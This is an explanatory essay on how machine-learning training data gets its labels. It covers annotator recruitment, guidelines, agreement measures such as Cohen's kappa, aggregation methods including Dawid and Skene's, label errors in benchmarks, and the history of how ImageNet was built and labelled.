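# Who labels the data that machine learning learns from, and how their circumstances shape it

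## How training data gets its labels

Data annotation means attaching labels to data so that a machine-learning system can learn from it. A label can be a word ("cat", "spam", "offensive"), a score, or a judgement that one chatbot answer is better than another. The people who attach the labels are called annotators. Each thing they label, such as an image, a comment or a pair of chatbot answers, is called an item. The client is the company or researcher that commissions and pays for the labels.

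Most labels are used for supervised learning, in which a program receives many labelled items and adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers then test it on labelled items that they held back. In both steps, they treat a set of labels as correct, which they call the ground truth. A program trained to detect offensive comments has no other source for what "offensive" means, so if the ground truth marks sarcasm about politicians as offensive, a successful program will do the same.

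Engineers usually take the finished dataset as given and work on the model. Historians, sociologists and some machine-learning researchers argue that how the dataset was made needs investigation too: who the annotators were, what they earned, what instructions they had, and what they decided when the instructions didn't cover a case. Following one item through the whole process is the easiest way to see what there is to investigate.

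### One comment, from website to model

A hypothetical comment under a local news video about parking fees reads, "Another stroke of genius from the clowns on the council." Researchers who want a model that detects offensive comments may or may not include it in their training examples.

A team first has to choose which posts to label. Most of what people post is harmless, so a random sample would contain few examples of what the team wants to detect, and many teams search by keyword instead. For *KOLD* (2022), a dataset of Korean comments on news articles and YouTube videos, the researchers used a list of keywords to pick the articles and videos. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, searched Twitter for phrases that often occur in insults. Of the tweets they found with "you are", 21% were offensive, compared with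 38% for "liberals" and 59% for tweets that Twitter's own filter had not passed as safe. The team aimed for about 30% offensive tweets overall, dropped some phrases that yielded too few, and took half of the tweets from political searches. It kept "he is" to avoid gender bias, although that phrase had yielded few offensive tweets in the trial.

For the Turkish part of *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), a competition in detecting offensive language, researchers sampled tweets evenly from the general stream instead of searching for offensive words. The resulting collection was mostly inoffensive and much closer to ordinary Twitter than such a search would have produced. Sampling choices like this determine whether a particular comment reaches an annotator at all.

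Next, someone defines the category. Zampieri and colleagues counted a post as offensive if it contained any profanity, or an insult or threat, "veiled or direct". The council comment probably qualifies under that definition, as a veiled insult to a group of people. So does a cheerful tweet that contains a swear word but insults nobody. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) uses the example of a dataset of hate against sexual minorities, a category that would exclude the council comment. The client also chooses how many labels to offer. Bhandari describes datasets with two labels, one with four (abusive, hateful, normal, spam), and one with a scale from −3 to 1.

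The client then writes the guidelines, which list the categories and explain when to apply each. For complicated projects these can run to many pages. On crowdsourcing websites they often fit on the screen beside the item, according to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), a review of 591 publications that introduced text datasets. It is good practice to try the guidelines on a small batch first and revise them, but only 22% of the publications with human annotators mentioned such a pilot.

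Guidelines also determine whose opinion annotators should give, sometimes without anyone noticing. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish a descriptive approach, which invites annotators to give their own view, from a prescriptive one, which tells them to apply a single view written down by the client. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive data, while a social media company enforcing its own rules needs prescriptive data. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets in their field don't deliberately follow either approach. Readers often cannot check which approach a dataset followed. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language technology papers published between 2018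 and 2025. The papers gave some account of recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned any annotator training for 18.7%.

The next step is recruiting annotators and setting entry conditions. *KOLD* required annotators to pass a qualification test and let nobody label more than 1% of the data, so the final dataset drew on 3,124 people. Clients also often include hidden test questions to which they already have an answer. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), every batch of five tweets contained one on which three expert linguists had agreed. Such questions catch people who click at random, but they can also exclude a careful annotator who reads the test item differently from the experts, and the client has no simple way to tell the two apart.

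Three annotators then see the council comment. One marks it offensive, because "clowns" is an insult and the council is a group of real people. Another thinks everyone talks about councils this way and marks it not offensive. The third hesitates, finds nothing about sarcasm in the guidelines, and marks it offensive. This is the only step the annotators carry out, and it may take each of them a few seconds.

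The client usually wants one label per item, so the next step is to combine the three annotators' answers, which is called aggregation. The most common method is a majority vote, which makes the comment's label "offensive". Klie and colleagues found majority voting in 34% of the datasets that needed aggregation. For another 46%, the publications either did not mention how the final label was chosen or did not explain it clearly.

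Other rules give other results:

- In *Overcoming Low-Resource Barriers in Tulu* (2025), a dataset in a language of southern India, three annotators judged each comment, and if all three chose different labels the team threw the comment out as ambiguous.
- In *AustroTox* (2024), a dataset of Austrian German posts, three "offensive" votes out of five made a post offensive, but two out of five did not make it inoffensive. The team discarded it. A narrow split therefore survived only when it leaned one way.
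- Google's Perspective API, a commercial tool for scoring comments, learned from the share of annotators, as Bhandari describes. If three out of ten found a text toxic, its label was 0.3. The council comment would get 0.67.
- Some statistical methods estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight the votes accordingly. Klie and colleagues found hardly anyone using them.

A client can also skip aggregation and publish disaggregated data, which keeps each annotator's label. Anyone who uses the data later can then see the dissenting vote on the council comment, which would be lost after a majority vote unless the client had kept the raw labels.

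Last, engineers train the model. Zampieri and colleagues used 13,240 of their 14,100 tweets for training and the other 860 for testing. Their best model flagged 63% of the test tweets labeled "offensive", and 78% of the tweets it flagged had that label. Both figures measure how closely the model's output matches the ground truth. If the council comment had been in the test set with the label "offensive", a model that gave it the dissenting annotator's label would have been marked wrong.

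### Three ways of hiring annotators

A crowdsourcing platform is a website where clients post small paid tasks for anyone who qualifies. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*). Its workers labelled ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs for training image recognition. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the site, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that clients, called "requesters", posted anything from surveys to content moderation, and that more than 500,000 people were once signed up. Clients typically know these annotators by their record. Klie and colleagues found that 26% of projects with human annotators filtered them, usually by how many tasks they had completed and what share of that work had been accepted.

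An annotation firm employs or contracts annotators and sells their labels to clients. Its annotators tend to have long practice in labelling but no expertise in the subject matter, so Klie and colleagues place them between the crowd and the specialist. Such a team is easier to train and correct, and can more easily tell the client when a guideline makes no sense, but the firm's managers stand between the annotators and the client. Scale AI and Surge AI are two large annotation firms, and much of their business involves chatbots. Their annotators write example answers and record which of two or more chatbot answers they prefer. Developers use these records, called preference data, to train the chatbot towards the answers that people preferred.

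For work that needs expertise, clients hire specialists, often through an intermediary. Doctors have long labelled X-rays, and recently developers have hired more professionals to teach and grade chatbots. One reason, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, is that a computer can check whether a piece of code runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. So developers pay people in those trades to write detailed criteria for good work. Mercor, one such intermediary, says it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But the people who take up specialist work also include laid-off professionals, underemployed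 writers and new graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

These arrangements overlap. Mercor is an intermediary, but to an annotator it can look much like an annotation firm. A writer in the 凤凰网 feature, who goes by Katya, wrote questions, ideal answers and grading criteria for her first project there. Her managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training.

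### Measuring agreement

Clients rarely have the right answers in advance, so they often treat agreement among annotators as a sign that the labels are good. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often annotators give the same label, usually with a correction for chance.

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments and give the same label to 80 of them. That sounds high. But if each of them calls half of the comments offensive, they would match on about 50 by luck alone: 25 that both happen to call offensive and 25 that both happen to call inoffensive. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, removes the luck:

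kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

By chance alone, the annotators would be expected to disagree on 50 comments. They agreed on 30 more comments than chance would predict, so kappa is 30/50, or 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The correction matters most when one label is rare. If each annotator marks only 10 of the 100 comments as offensive, and no comment appears on both lists, they still agree on 80 comments, all of which both marked inoffensive. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11, meaning they agree slightly less often than chance would predict. For larger groups of annotators, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

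There is no good answer to how much agreement between labelers is enough. On one widely used scale, 0.60 counts as "moderate" agreement, while Krippendorff regards labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable. Klie and colleagues, who collect several such scales, call the cut-offs arbitrary and find no theoretical basis for them.

The figure also depends heavily on what the client asked. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three randomly assigned groups of 20 annotators. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.20. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 0.78. The last group got the same question about criteria but only a short definition, and reached 0.15. The jump to 0.78 therefore came from the guidelines. The annotators who had them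 learned to apply somebody's definition consistently, which is useful to anyone who wants that definition but doesn't show that the annotators agreed with it.

Klie and colleagues argue that agreement among labelers shows that a process gives stable results, which good labels require, but that a stable process can still miss what the client meant to capture. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because some questions have no single right answer.

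A unanimous label needs explaining as much as a split one does. If all three annotators had called the council comment offensive, they might have been reporting their own reactions, or applying a guideline they privately disagreed with. In the two-to-one split, the dissenting annotator may have misread the comment, or may have understood it and disagreed. After a majority vote, the engineer receives the same label, "offensive", in every one of these cases, and cannot tell from it whether the annotators agreed, or why.

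## The view that disagreement between annotators is error

Many engineers treat disagreement between annotators as measurement error. They believe that most items have a right label, that each annotator gets it wrong at a measurable rate, and that statistical methods can recover it from several imperfect answers.

One item from an early study of crowdsourcing supports the view that disagreement is error. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk which sense of "president" a sentence used. One sentence began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", and the expert answer key labeled this president the head of a company. Nine of ten untrained annotators disagreed with the key, and they were right. Ten cheap answers were enough to find the mistake, and explaining it doesn't require knowing the expert's background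 or values.

The engineering view also goes further than the agreement measures described above. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter pointed out that a kappa describes a whole set of labels, so it cannot identify the better annotator or the doubtful items. Kappa also counts shared mistakes as agreement. If two annotators are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on 4% of items (0.2 × 0.2).

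### Finding the right label without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate how often annotators of medical records are wrong without knowing the right answers. This is useful because a client who had the right answers wouldn't need the annotators. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), the data came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every patient three times, several weeks apart. Nobody knew the patients' true categories.

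The method assumes that each item has one true label, which stays hidden. Each annotator has an error table, which lists, for every true label, how often that annotator gives each possible answer. The method estimates the labels and the tables together:

1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Count how often each annotator departs from them, and in which direction, to fill in the error tables. Also count how common each label is.
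3. Use the tables to work out afresh how probable each label is for each item. An annotator with a good record now counts for more.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

As an invented example of step 3, suppose half of all comments are offensive. The tables show that annotator A is right 90% of the time, whatever the true label, and that B and C are each right 60% of the time. A marks the council comment "offensive", and B and C mark it "not offensive".

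If the comment is offensive, A is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is not, A is wrong and the other two are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The two cases were equally likely to begin with, so the probability of "offensive" is

0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

The method therefore gives A's label rather than the majority's. It would take six annotators like B to outweigh her. The result also depends on how common offensive comments are assumed to be at the start. If that figure were only 10%, the same three votes would give "offensive" a probability of about 0.31.

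An annotator's error table gives more information than an accuracy score. A squeamish annotator might flag 95% of offensive comments but also 40% of harmless ones. Her flag is then fairly weak evidence that a comment is offensive, but her pass is strong evidence that it is harmless, since she passes 60% of harmless comments and only 5% of offensive ones. A plain vote would ignore this difference. When answers are weighted using these tables, an annotator who gives the same mix of answers whatever the item has no influence on the result.

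Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to identify which dictionary sense of a word each sentence used. They took 45 English words, with about 1,000 sentences for most of them. Trained students had already done similar work but often agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.50 for 20 of the words. The researchers then collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 people on Mechanical Turk. For 42 of the 45 words, the method assigned a label with a probability above 0.99 to about 80% or more of the sentences. Each finished label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels.

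But that 0.99 is the method's own estimate, and the researchers had no independent answer key to check it against. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) used reference labels for 39 datasets with human annotators. They found that Dawid and Skene's method was overconfident, meaning its labels were right less often than its probabilities implied. The majority vote, with the share of votes read as a probability, was underconfident. If a thousand annotators are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 700 will choose the right label. The majority is then almost certainly correct, but its share of the vote is only 0.70. On the sentence pairs from Snow's study, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.8 percentage points for Dawid and Skene's method and 16.9 for the majority vote.

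A likely reason for the overconfidence is that the method treats annotators' mistakes as unrelated once the true label is fixed. Suppose that, starting from even odds, five annotators who are each right 70% of the time all answer "offensive". If they judge independently, the probability that they are right is about 0.99. If they all picked up the same habit from the same vague guideline, their five answers provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is 0.70.

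### Gold questions and the first tests of crowdsourcing

A client who can get a few right answers in advance can measure accuracy more directly with the hidden test questions described earlier, which engineers call gold questions. Clients use the scores to turn weak annotators away or to fill in their error tables. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, mentions a rule of thumb from earlier research on estimation tasks that sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels an annotator gives, so someone who labels 400 items would get 20.

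They also describe two drawbacks of gold questions. If the pool is small, annotators notice the repeats and flag them. Gold questions also need known right answers, which are hard to find for the kind of data clients tend to crowdsource.

Some clients show annotators how they did on the gold questions, so that the questions train them as well as test them. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to draw a box around every face in a photograph, with up to 14 faces in each. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers tried five standard remedies, including bonuses and splitting the task into smaller parts, and only the visible gold questions helped. The best version, which added warnings and rewards, raised accuracy by 7.5% over the original task. This result fits the engineering view closely, because a missed face is an oversight and people make fewer of these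 oversights when they learn about them.

In 2008, researchers did not yet know whether untrained strangers could produce usable labels for language research. Snow and colleagues chose five tasks that experts had already labeled and collected ten labels per item, paying $25.82 for 21,690 labels in total.

| Task | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions and overall tone of a headline | 100 | On average, four annotators together matched one expert |
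| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | Correlation of 0.952 with published ratings; an earlier study had reached 0.958 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | Majority vote matched up to 89.7% of the expert labels |
| Decide which of two events came first | 462 | Majority vote matched 94% |
| Choose the sense of "president" | 177 | Majority vote matched 99.4%, and 100% once the key was corrected |

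The researchers then treated the expert labels on some items as correct, used them to learn each annotator's habits, and weighted the votes on the remaining items accordingly. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points for the sentence pairs and 3.4 for the events.

Snow and colleagues trained simple programs to predict the headline ratings, some from a single expert's labels and some from a single set of crowd labels. For five of the seven ratings, the crowd-trained program did better on average. They suggest this may be because individuals, including experts, have strong biases, which partly cancel out in a set of labels from several people. But success was measured against the average rating of the other experts. The experiment shows that one average comes close to another, which is useful, but it doesn't establish that a headline contains a correct amount of fear. Fear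 was the one rating on which even ten annotators together didn't match an expert.

### Errors in the answer key

The mislabelled Egyptian president was one mistake in a key of 177 items. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for such mistakes in ten of the most widely used test sets, which cover images, text and audio. For each set, they used a trained model to flag items whose labels looked unlikely. For nearly all the sets, five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item, or each item in a random sample if there were too many to check. The workers saw the existing label and the model's alternative, and could choose either, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five accepted the existing label, it counted as an error.

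About half of the flagged items turned out to be errors. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick drawings. For ImageNet, they checked 5,440 flagged photographs out of 50,000 and confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6% of the full 50,000.

However, only about half of the 2,916 "errors" had a replacement label that most checkers agreed on. Most checkers preferred the model's alternative in 1,428 cases, thought both labels fitted in 597, and thought neither fitted in 293. In the other 598, no answer won a majority. With film reviews labelled positive or negative, the checkers failed to reach a majority on 552 of 725.

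Experts then reviewed 1,934 ImageNet photographs, including a sample that the model had not flagged, and spent 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd's five. They found problems with 16% of the unflagged photographs, which raises the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. But in more than half of those cases, the experts judged that both labels applied. A photograph of a dog on a sofa, for example, has no single right label if "dog" and "sofa" are both on the list. Plain mistakes therefore affect well below 20% of ImageNet, and many of the other problems arise because each photograph is allowed only one label.

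Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet and found that correcting the label errors hardly changed the overall ranking but nearly reversed the ranking on the photographs whose labels were corrected. On those photographs, the model that best matched the original labels fell from 1st place to 29th, and a much smaller model rose from last to first. The researchers' explanation is that large models had learned to imitate the annotators' systematic mistakes. One of the 34 models had proposed all the corrections, which would favor models that make similar predictions, so part of the reversal may come from how the researchers chose the photographs. Even so, a model that scores well by repeating errors in the test labels is a problem for anyone who chooses models by their test scores.

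Audits like this are part of what engineers call data-centric AI, which means leaving the model as it is and trying to improve the dataset rather than taking it as given. The tools are now easy to use. Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* describes software that scores labels by combining the annotators' labels with a trained model's predictions. It can assess an item that only one person has labelled, which no voting rule can do. But if the model learned from the same annotators, its predictions may well match a mistake that most of them share, making the mistake look correct.

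Projects from 2025 and 2026 show that this kind of quality control has become routine and can be severe. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) built a dataset of common-sense judgements about how long things last. It collected five labels per task, scored each annotator's competence statistically and filtered out unreliable responses, repeating this for every batch until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6. The resulting agreement is not evidence about the labels, because the researchers kept filtering until they reached it.

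*DialToM* (2026), a test of how well language models understand the people in a conversation, removed items instead of annotators. It applied Dawid and Skene's method and dropped borderline cases on which people disagreed. This left 83% of the items for one task and 54% for a harder one, predicting where a conversation would go. Specialists then got nearly all the remaining items right. Dropping the borderline cases is reasonable for a test, since a question with no clear answer is a poor way to grade anyone. But the assumption that each item has one right answer holds in the finished dataset partly because nearly half of the harder task's items were removed.

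Language models now also serve as annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine the answers of two language models, starting from 400 human labels. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a huge collection of web pages, six people labelled 1,150 documents by subject, type and level. Each person agreed more with two language models than with the other people. This could happen because each person makes scattered mistakes while the models stay near the middle, or because the models have simply learned the most common reading.

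Majority voting, the simplest method, is still used for subjective tasks, where it is hardest to justify. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) labels a dataset of harmful posts about US elections by the majority vote of three annotators, and describes this as common practice for subjective tasks. It defends the method by citing a proof that the error rate falls exponentially as annotators are added, but the proof only helps if each post has a true label.

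### Carelessness or another reading

That assumption is the weak point of the approach, as a second invented example shows. Five annotators label 100 comments, of which 20 are sarcastic remarks about politicians. All five agree that 30 of the other 80 are offensive and 50 are not. Three annotators think the sarcastic comments are offensive too. The other two, after thinking about it, consider them ordinary political speech.

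Dawid and Skene's method will treat the majority's reading as the truth and count 50 comments as offensive. The two dissenters marked only 30 of those 50, so their error tables will show that they miss 40% of offensive comments. An annotator who agreed with the majority about sarcasm but was half asleep, and overlooked 20 of the 50 at random, would have the same error table. The method can't distinguish this annotator from a dissenter, so it would discount both equally.

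The raw labels can help distinguish a sleepy annotator from the two dissenters. A sleepy annotator's misses are scattered, while the dissenters depart from the majority on the same 20 comments, all of one kind. The basic method doesn't use this pattern, because it treats annotators' mistakes as unrelated. Anyone who has each annotator's individual labels can look for it.

Even the medical ratings that inspired the method may involve this problem. In *ASA physical status classifications* (1978), 255 anaesthesiologists rated ten hypothetical patients on a standard scale of health before surgery. On average they rated about six of the ten consistently. Their ratings of the other four varied widely, and they disagreed mainly over age, obesity, anaemia and an earlier heart attack. This pattern suggests that the doctors disagreed about questions the scale left open, such as whether being old counts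 as being less healthy, since careless mistakes would have affected all kinds of patients.

Sometimes the categories are at fault. For the verb "meet", Passonneau and Carpenter found that in 19% of cases the trained annotator chose "fill or meet a want or need" where most of the crowd chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". It is hard to say who was wrong, because the two definitions overlap. The dictionary's editors later removed the second one.

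The one-label assumption is soundest where someone can settle a dispute by checking the item again. In transcription, a listener who doubts the transcript can replay the recording to check what the speaker said. Annotators counting faces in a photograph can count again, although they may need guidelines on whether to include reflections and posters. The assumption also suits reading handwritten digits and ordering most events in a story. It is doubtful for offensiveness, emotion and anything else where two people can examine the same item with equal care, agree on all the facts and still choose different labels. Many tasks contain both kinds of item. Even in a dataset about offensiveness, an annotator may choose a minority label because they overlooked a swear word, so not every minority label is a considered opinion.

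One good reply from engineers is to improve the statistics. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's method to account for differences between items as well as annotators, since some items are harder than others and some invite guessing. In the example above, such a method could attribute part of the disagreement to the sarcastic comments and lower the dissenters' estimated accuracy less. Other researchers have begun to model mistakes that several annotators share, at least where the annotators are language models, according to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026). Both extensions address real weaknesses, but calling an item difficult still assumes it has a right answer that people struggle to find, and the dissenters didn't find the sarcastic comments difficult. Models that keep each annotator's view go further, because they drop the single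 true label.

I think the engineers' better reply is the practical one that a website has to either remove the council comment or leave it up, so somebody must choose one label, and a method that weighs the evidence is better than a majority vote. Clients can also define the right answer in written guidelines, as in the prescriptive approach. An annotator who then ignores the guidelines because of a private opinion has made an error in the ordinary sense. Röttger and colleagues got much higher agreement when they used detailed guidelines, which suggests that annotators can work this way. The error tables then measure how far each annotator departs from the client's definition, but whether that definition is good has to be argued on other grounds.

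## The view that making datasets needs historical and social study

To judge a client's definition, it helps to know who chose the categories, what else they considered, and why other people accepted the result. Some historians, sociologists and machine-learning researchers want to study these questions in their own right. They also think the nature of machine learning gives its researchers a reason to neglect them.

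A benchmark is a public dataset on which many teams train and test their models. Their scores are comparable only if nobody changes the data, so researchers have good reason to leave a benchmark alone even when they know its faults.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how this habit took hold in American speech recognition. In the mid-1980s, funders were wary of AI because its results had so often fallen short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, proposed regular tests on shared data, which let funders see progress. Researchers at first resisted testing twice a year, but they eventually tested their systems every hour.

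One of the programme's datasets, TIMIT, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 578 were white. The makers recorded a few people with foreign accents but left them off the published disc. A model could do well on these voices and badly on everyone else's, and its score on TIMIT would not show this.

People can also go on using a benchmark after the details of how it was made have been lost. MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, combines the handwriting of American census employees and high school students. Its creators reshuffled the two groups, but no exact record of the procedure survived, and other researchers later had to reconstruct it by matching images.

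Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, describe a vicious circle. Because everyone uses the same data, papers differ in their models, so researchers explain their models at length while the dataset seems to need no explanation. Poor documentation then makes building datasets look unimportant, which gives the next team less reason to document theirs.

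### Four research questions

Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, turned this complaint into a research programme. They call it a genealogy, a term from the philosopher Michel Foucault for tracing how a practice that now seems natural came about. They compare benchmarks to infrastructure such as water pipes, which people stop noticing as long as it works. Their programme has four questions:

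- How do the creators of datasets explain their decisions? The researchers proposed to read dataset papers closely, including for what the authors assume without stating it.
- Under what circumstances did people make the best-known datasets? This calls for interviews with the creators and with others who worked on them.
- How did a few datasets become authoritative? Denton and colleagues compare them with the fruit fly, which biologists adopted partly because it was cheap and easy to handle. They wanted to examine citations and the institutions behind them.
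- How do people collect and label data now? Much of the negotiation leaves no written record, so the researchers proposed long periods of observation in computer science centres such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal.

The paper is a short statement of plans and reports no findings. Denton and colleagues say they want outsiders to be able to contest the choices in a dataset as well as see them, because seeing how a system works is of little use to someone who cannot change it. Their choice of field sites leaves a gap, though, because an observer in a Toronto laboratory would meet the people who design datasets but few of the people who label them. Other researchers have since visited labelers in annotation firms.

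### The making of ImageNet

ImageNet, the photograph collection whose label errors Northcutt and colleagues counted, is the standard case. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". WordNet has about 80,000 sets of nouns, and the team hoped to find 500 to 1,000 good photographs for most of them. WordNet therefore fixed the possible labels before anyone looked at the photographs.

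For each category, the team searched for the synonyms on several image search engines. It also added words from higher up the hierarchy, such as "dog" to "whippet", and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate photographs per category, and each photograph's proposed label was the search term that found it.

Most of the candidates were wrong. According to Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, a talk by the project's leader, on average 26% of the results for mammals showed the right animal. The figure was 80% for bottlenose dolphins but only 4% for walruses. Somebody had to look at everything, and Li estimated how long that would take if three people checked each photograph at a rate of two per second:

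40,000 categories × 10,000 photographs × 3 checks ÷ 2 per second = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

On her slide, she concludes that "no graduate students would want to do this project!" In the summer of 2008 the team discovered crowdsourcing, and by December it had three million images.

Annotators on Mechanical Turk saw a page of candidate photographs with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected the ones that contained the object. An early version of the page read "Click on the good images." Some annotators skipped the definitions, which mattered because WordNet lists unfamiliar senses of familiar words, such as "keyboard" for a board with hooks for hanging up keys. The team added a quiz on the definition.

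The number of votes a photograph needed depended on the category. For each one, the team first collected at least ten votes on a sample of photographs, and used them to estimate how likely a photograph was to be good after any given set of votes. Annotators then kept voting on each remaining photograph until the estimate was high enough. The published examples compare an easy category with a hard one:

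| Votes so far | Probability that it shows a cat | Probability that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |

A separate group of people checked a sample of 80 ImageNet categories and judged 99.7% of the photographs correct. Engineers favour this kind of careful quality control. ImageNet eventually held over 14 million images in 21,841 categories, according to *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020), whereas earlier collections had held tens of thousands. Hardt and Recht put the number of annotators at about 49,000, from 167 countries.

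The 2009 paper explains the votes in detail but says little about the voters, whom it calls "users". Li's talk does raise the subject, with a slide that reads "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" The next slides show charts from another researcher's general survey of Mechanical Turk, one of which marks a typical Stanford graduate student's income for comparison. The charts describe the platform's workforce as a whole, so a later researcher cannot learn from them who decided which photographs showed a Burmese cat.

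### How ImageNet became the measure of progress

From 2010 to 2017, an annual competition used a subset of the dataset, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) describe how entrants moved to deep learning, which uses many-layered networks and now dominates AI. Nobody entered a deep learning model in the first two years. In 2012 the only such entry, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning.

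Researchers soon treated ImageNet scores as a measure of progress in the whole field. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a philosophical study, reports that the error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. It examines when a better ImageNet score is evidence of better image classification in general. That depends partly on what the 1,000 categories cover: 118 are dog breeds, and only three are kinds of people (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

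Denton and colleagues add that ImageNet's success changed who could take part, because deep learning needed large datasets and special hardware that mainly large technology companies and major universities could afford. A historian still has to separate ImageNet's influence from AlexNet's merits, since a method that beat its rivals by ten points would probably have attracted attention on any respected test.

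### How the voting question shaped the labels

ImageNet's annotators only confirmed or rejected the label used to search for each image, without knowing what the other categories were. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) investigated the effects of this in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*.

They took 10,000 photographs, ten from each of the competition's categories. Untrained people cannot be expected to choose among 1,000 labels, so they first collected about 14 plausible labels for each photograph from ImageNet's label and the top five predictions of ten models. Then they ran two tasks on Mechanical Turk, each with nine annotators per item.

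The first task imitated the original procedure. Annotators saw one label and a grid of 48 photographs, and ticked every photograph that contained the object. In the second task, they saw one photograph beside the few labels that had received votes. They picked one label for each object and said which object was the main one. The researchers skipped this task for photographs on which ImageNet's label was clearly ahead, which left 6,761 photographs.

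In the yes-or-no task, annotators chose another label at least as often as ImageNet's for nearly 40% of the photographs. They sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for a photograph of a single object. They accepted far fewer when they compared the labels side by side, so much of the confusion came from the form of the question. The competition includes 24 breeds of terrier, and someone who sees a small shaggy dog under the heading "Lhasa apso" has little reason to say no.

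If annotators would have confirmed any of several labels, the search results in effect determined the final one. When a search for one breed returned photographs of another, annotators would probably have voted to confirm the wrong label. A dataset can pass a 99.7% accuracy check and still have these problems, because people who check whether a label fits a photograph won't necessarily notice that another label fits it better.

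More than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from at least two categories. In 650 of these 2,156 photographs, most annotators considered the main object to be something other than ImageNet's label. In some photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, the military uniform is much more prominent. Models still tended to give ImageNet's label. Tsipras and colleagues suspect the models had learned that ImageNet's helmet photographs often include uniforms, but its uniform photographs don't often include helmets. Using this pattern improves a model's score on ImageNet, but the pattern may be useless elsewhere.

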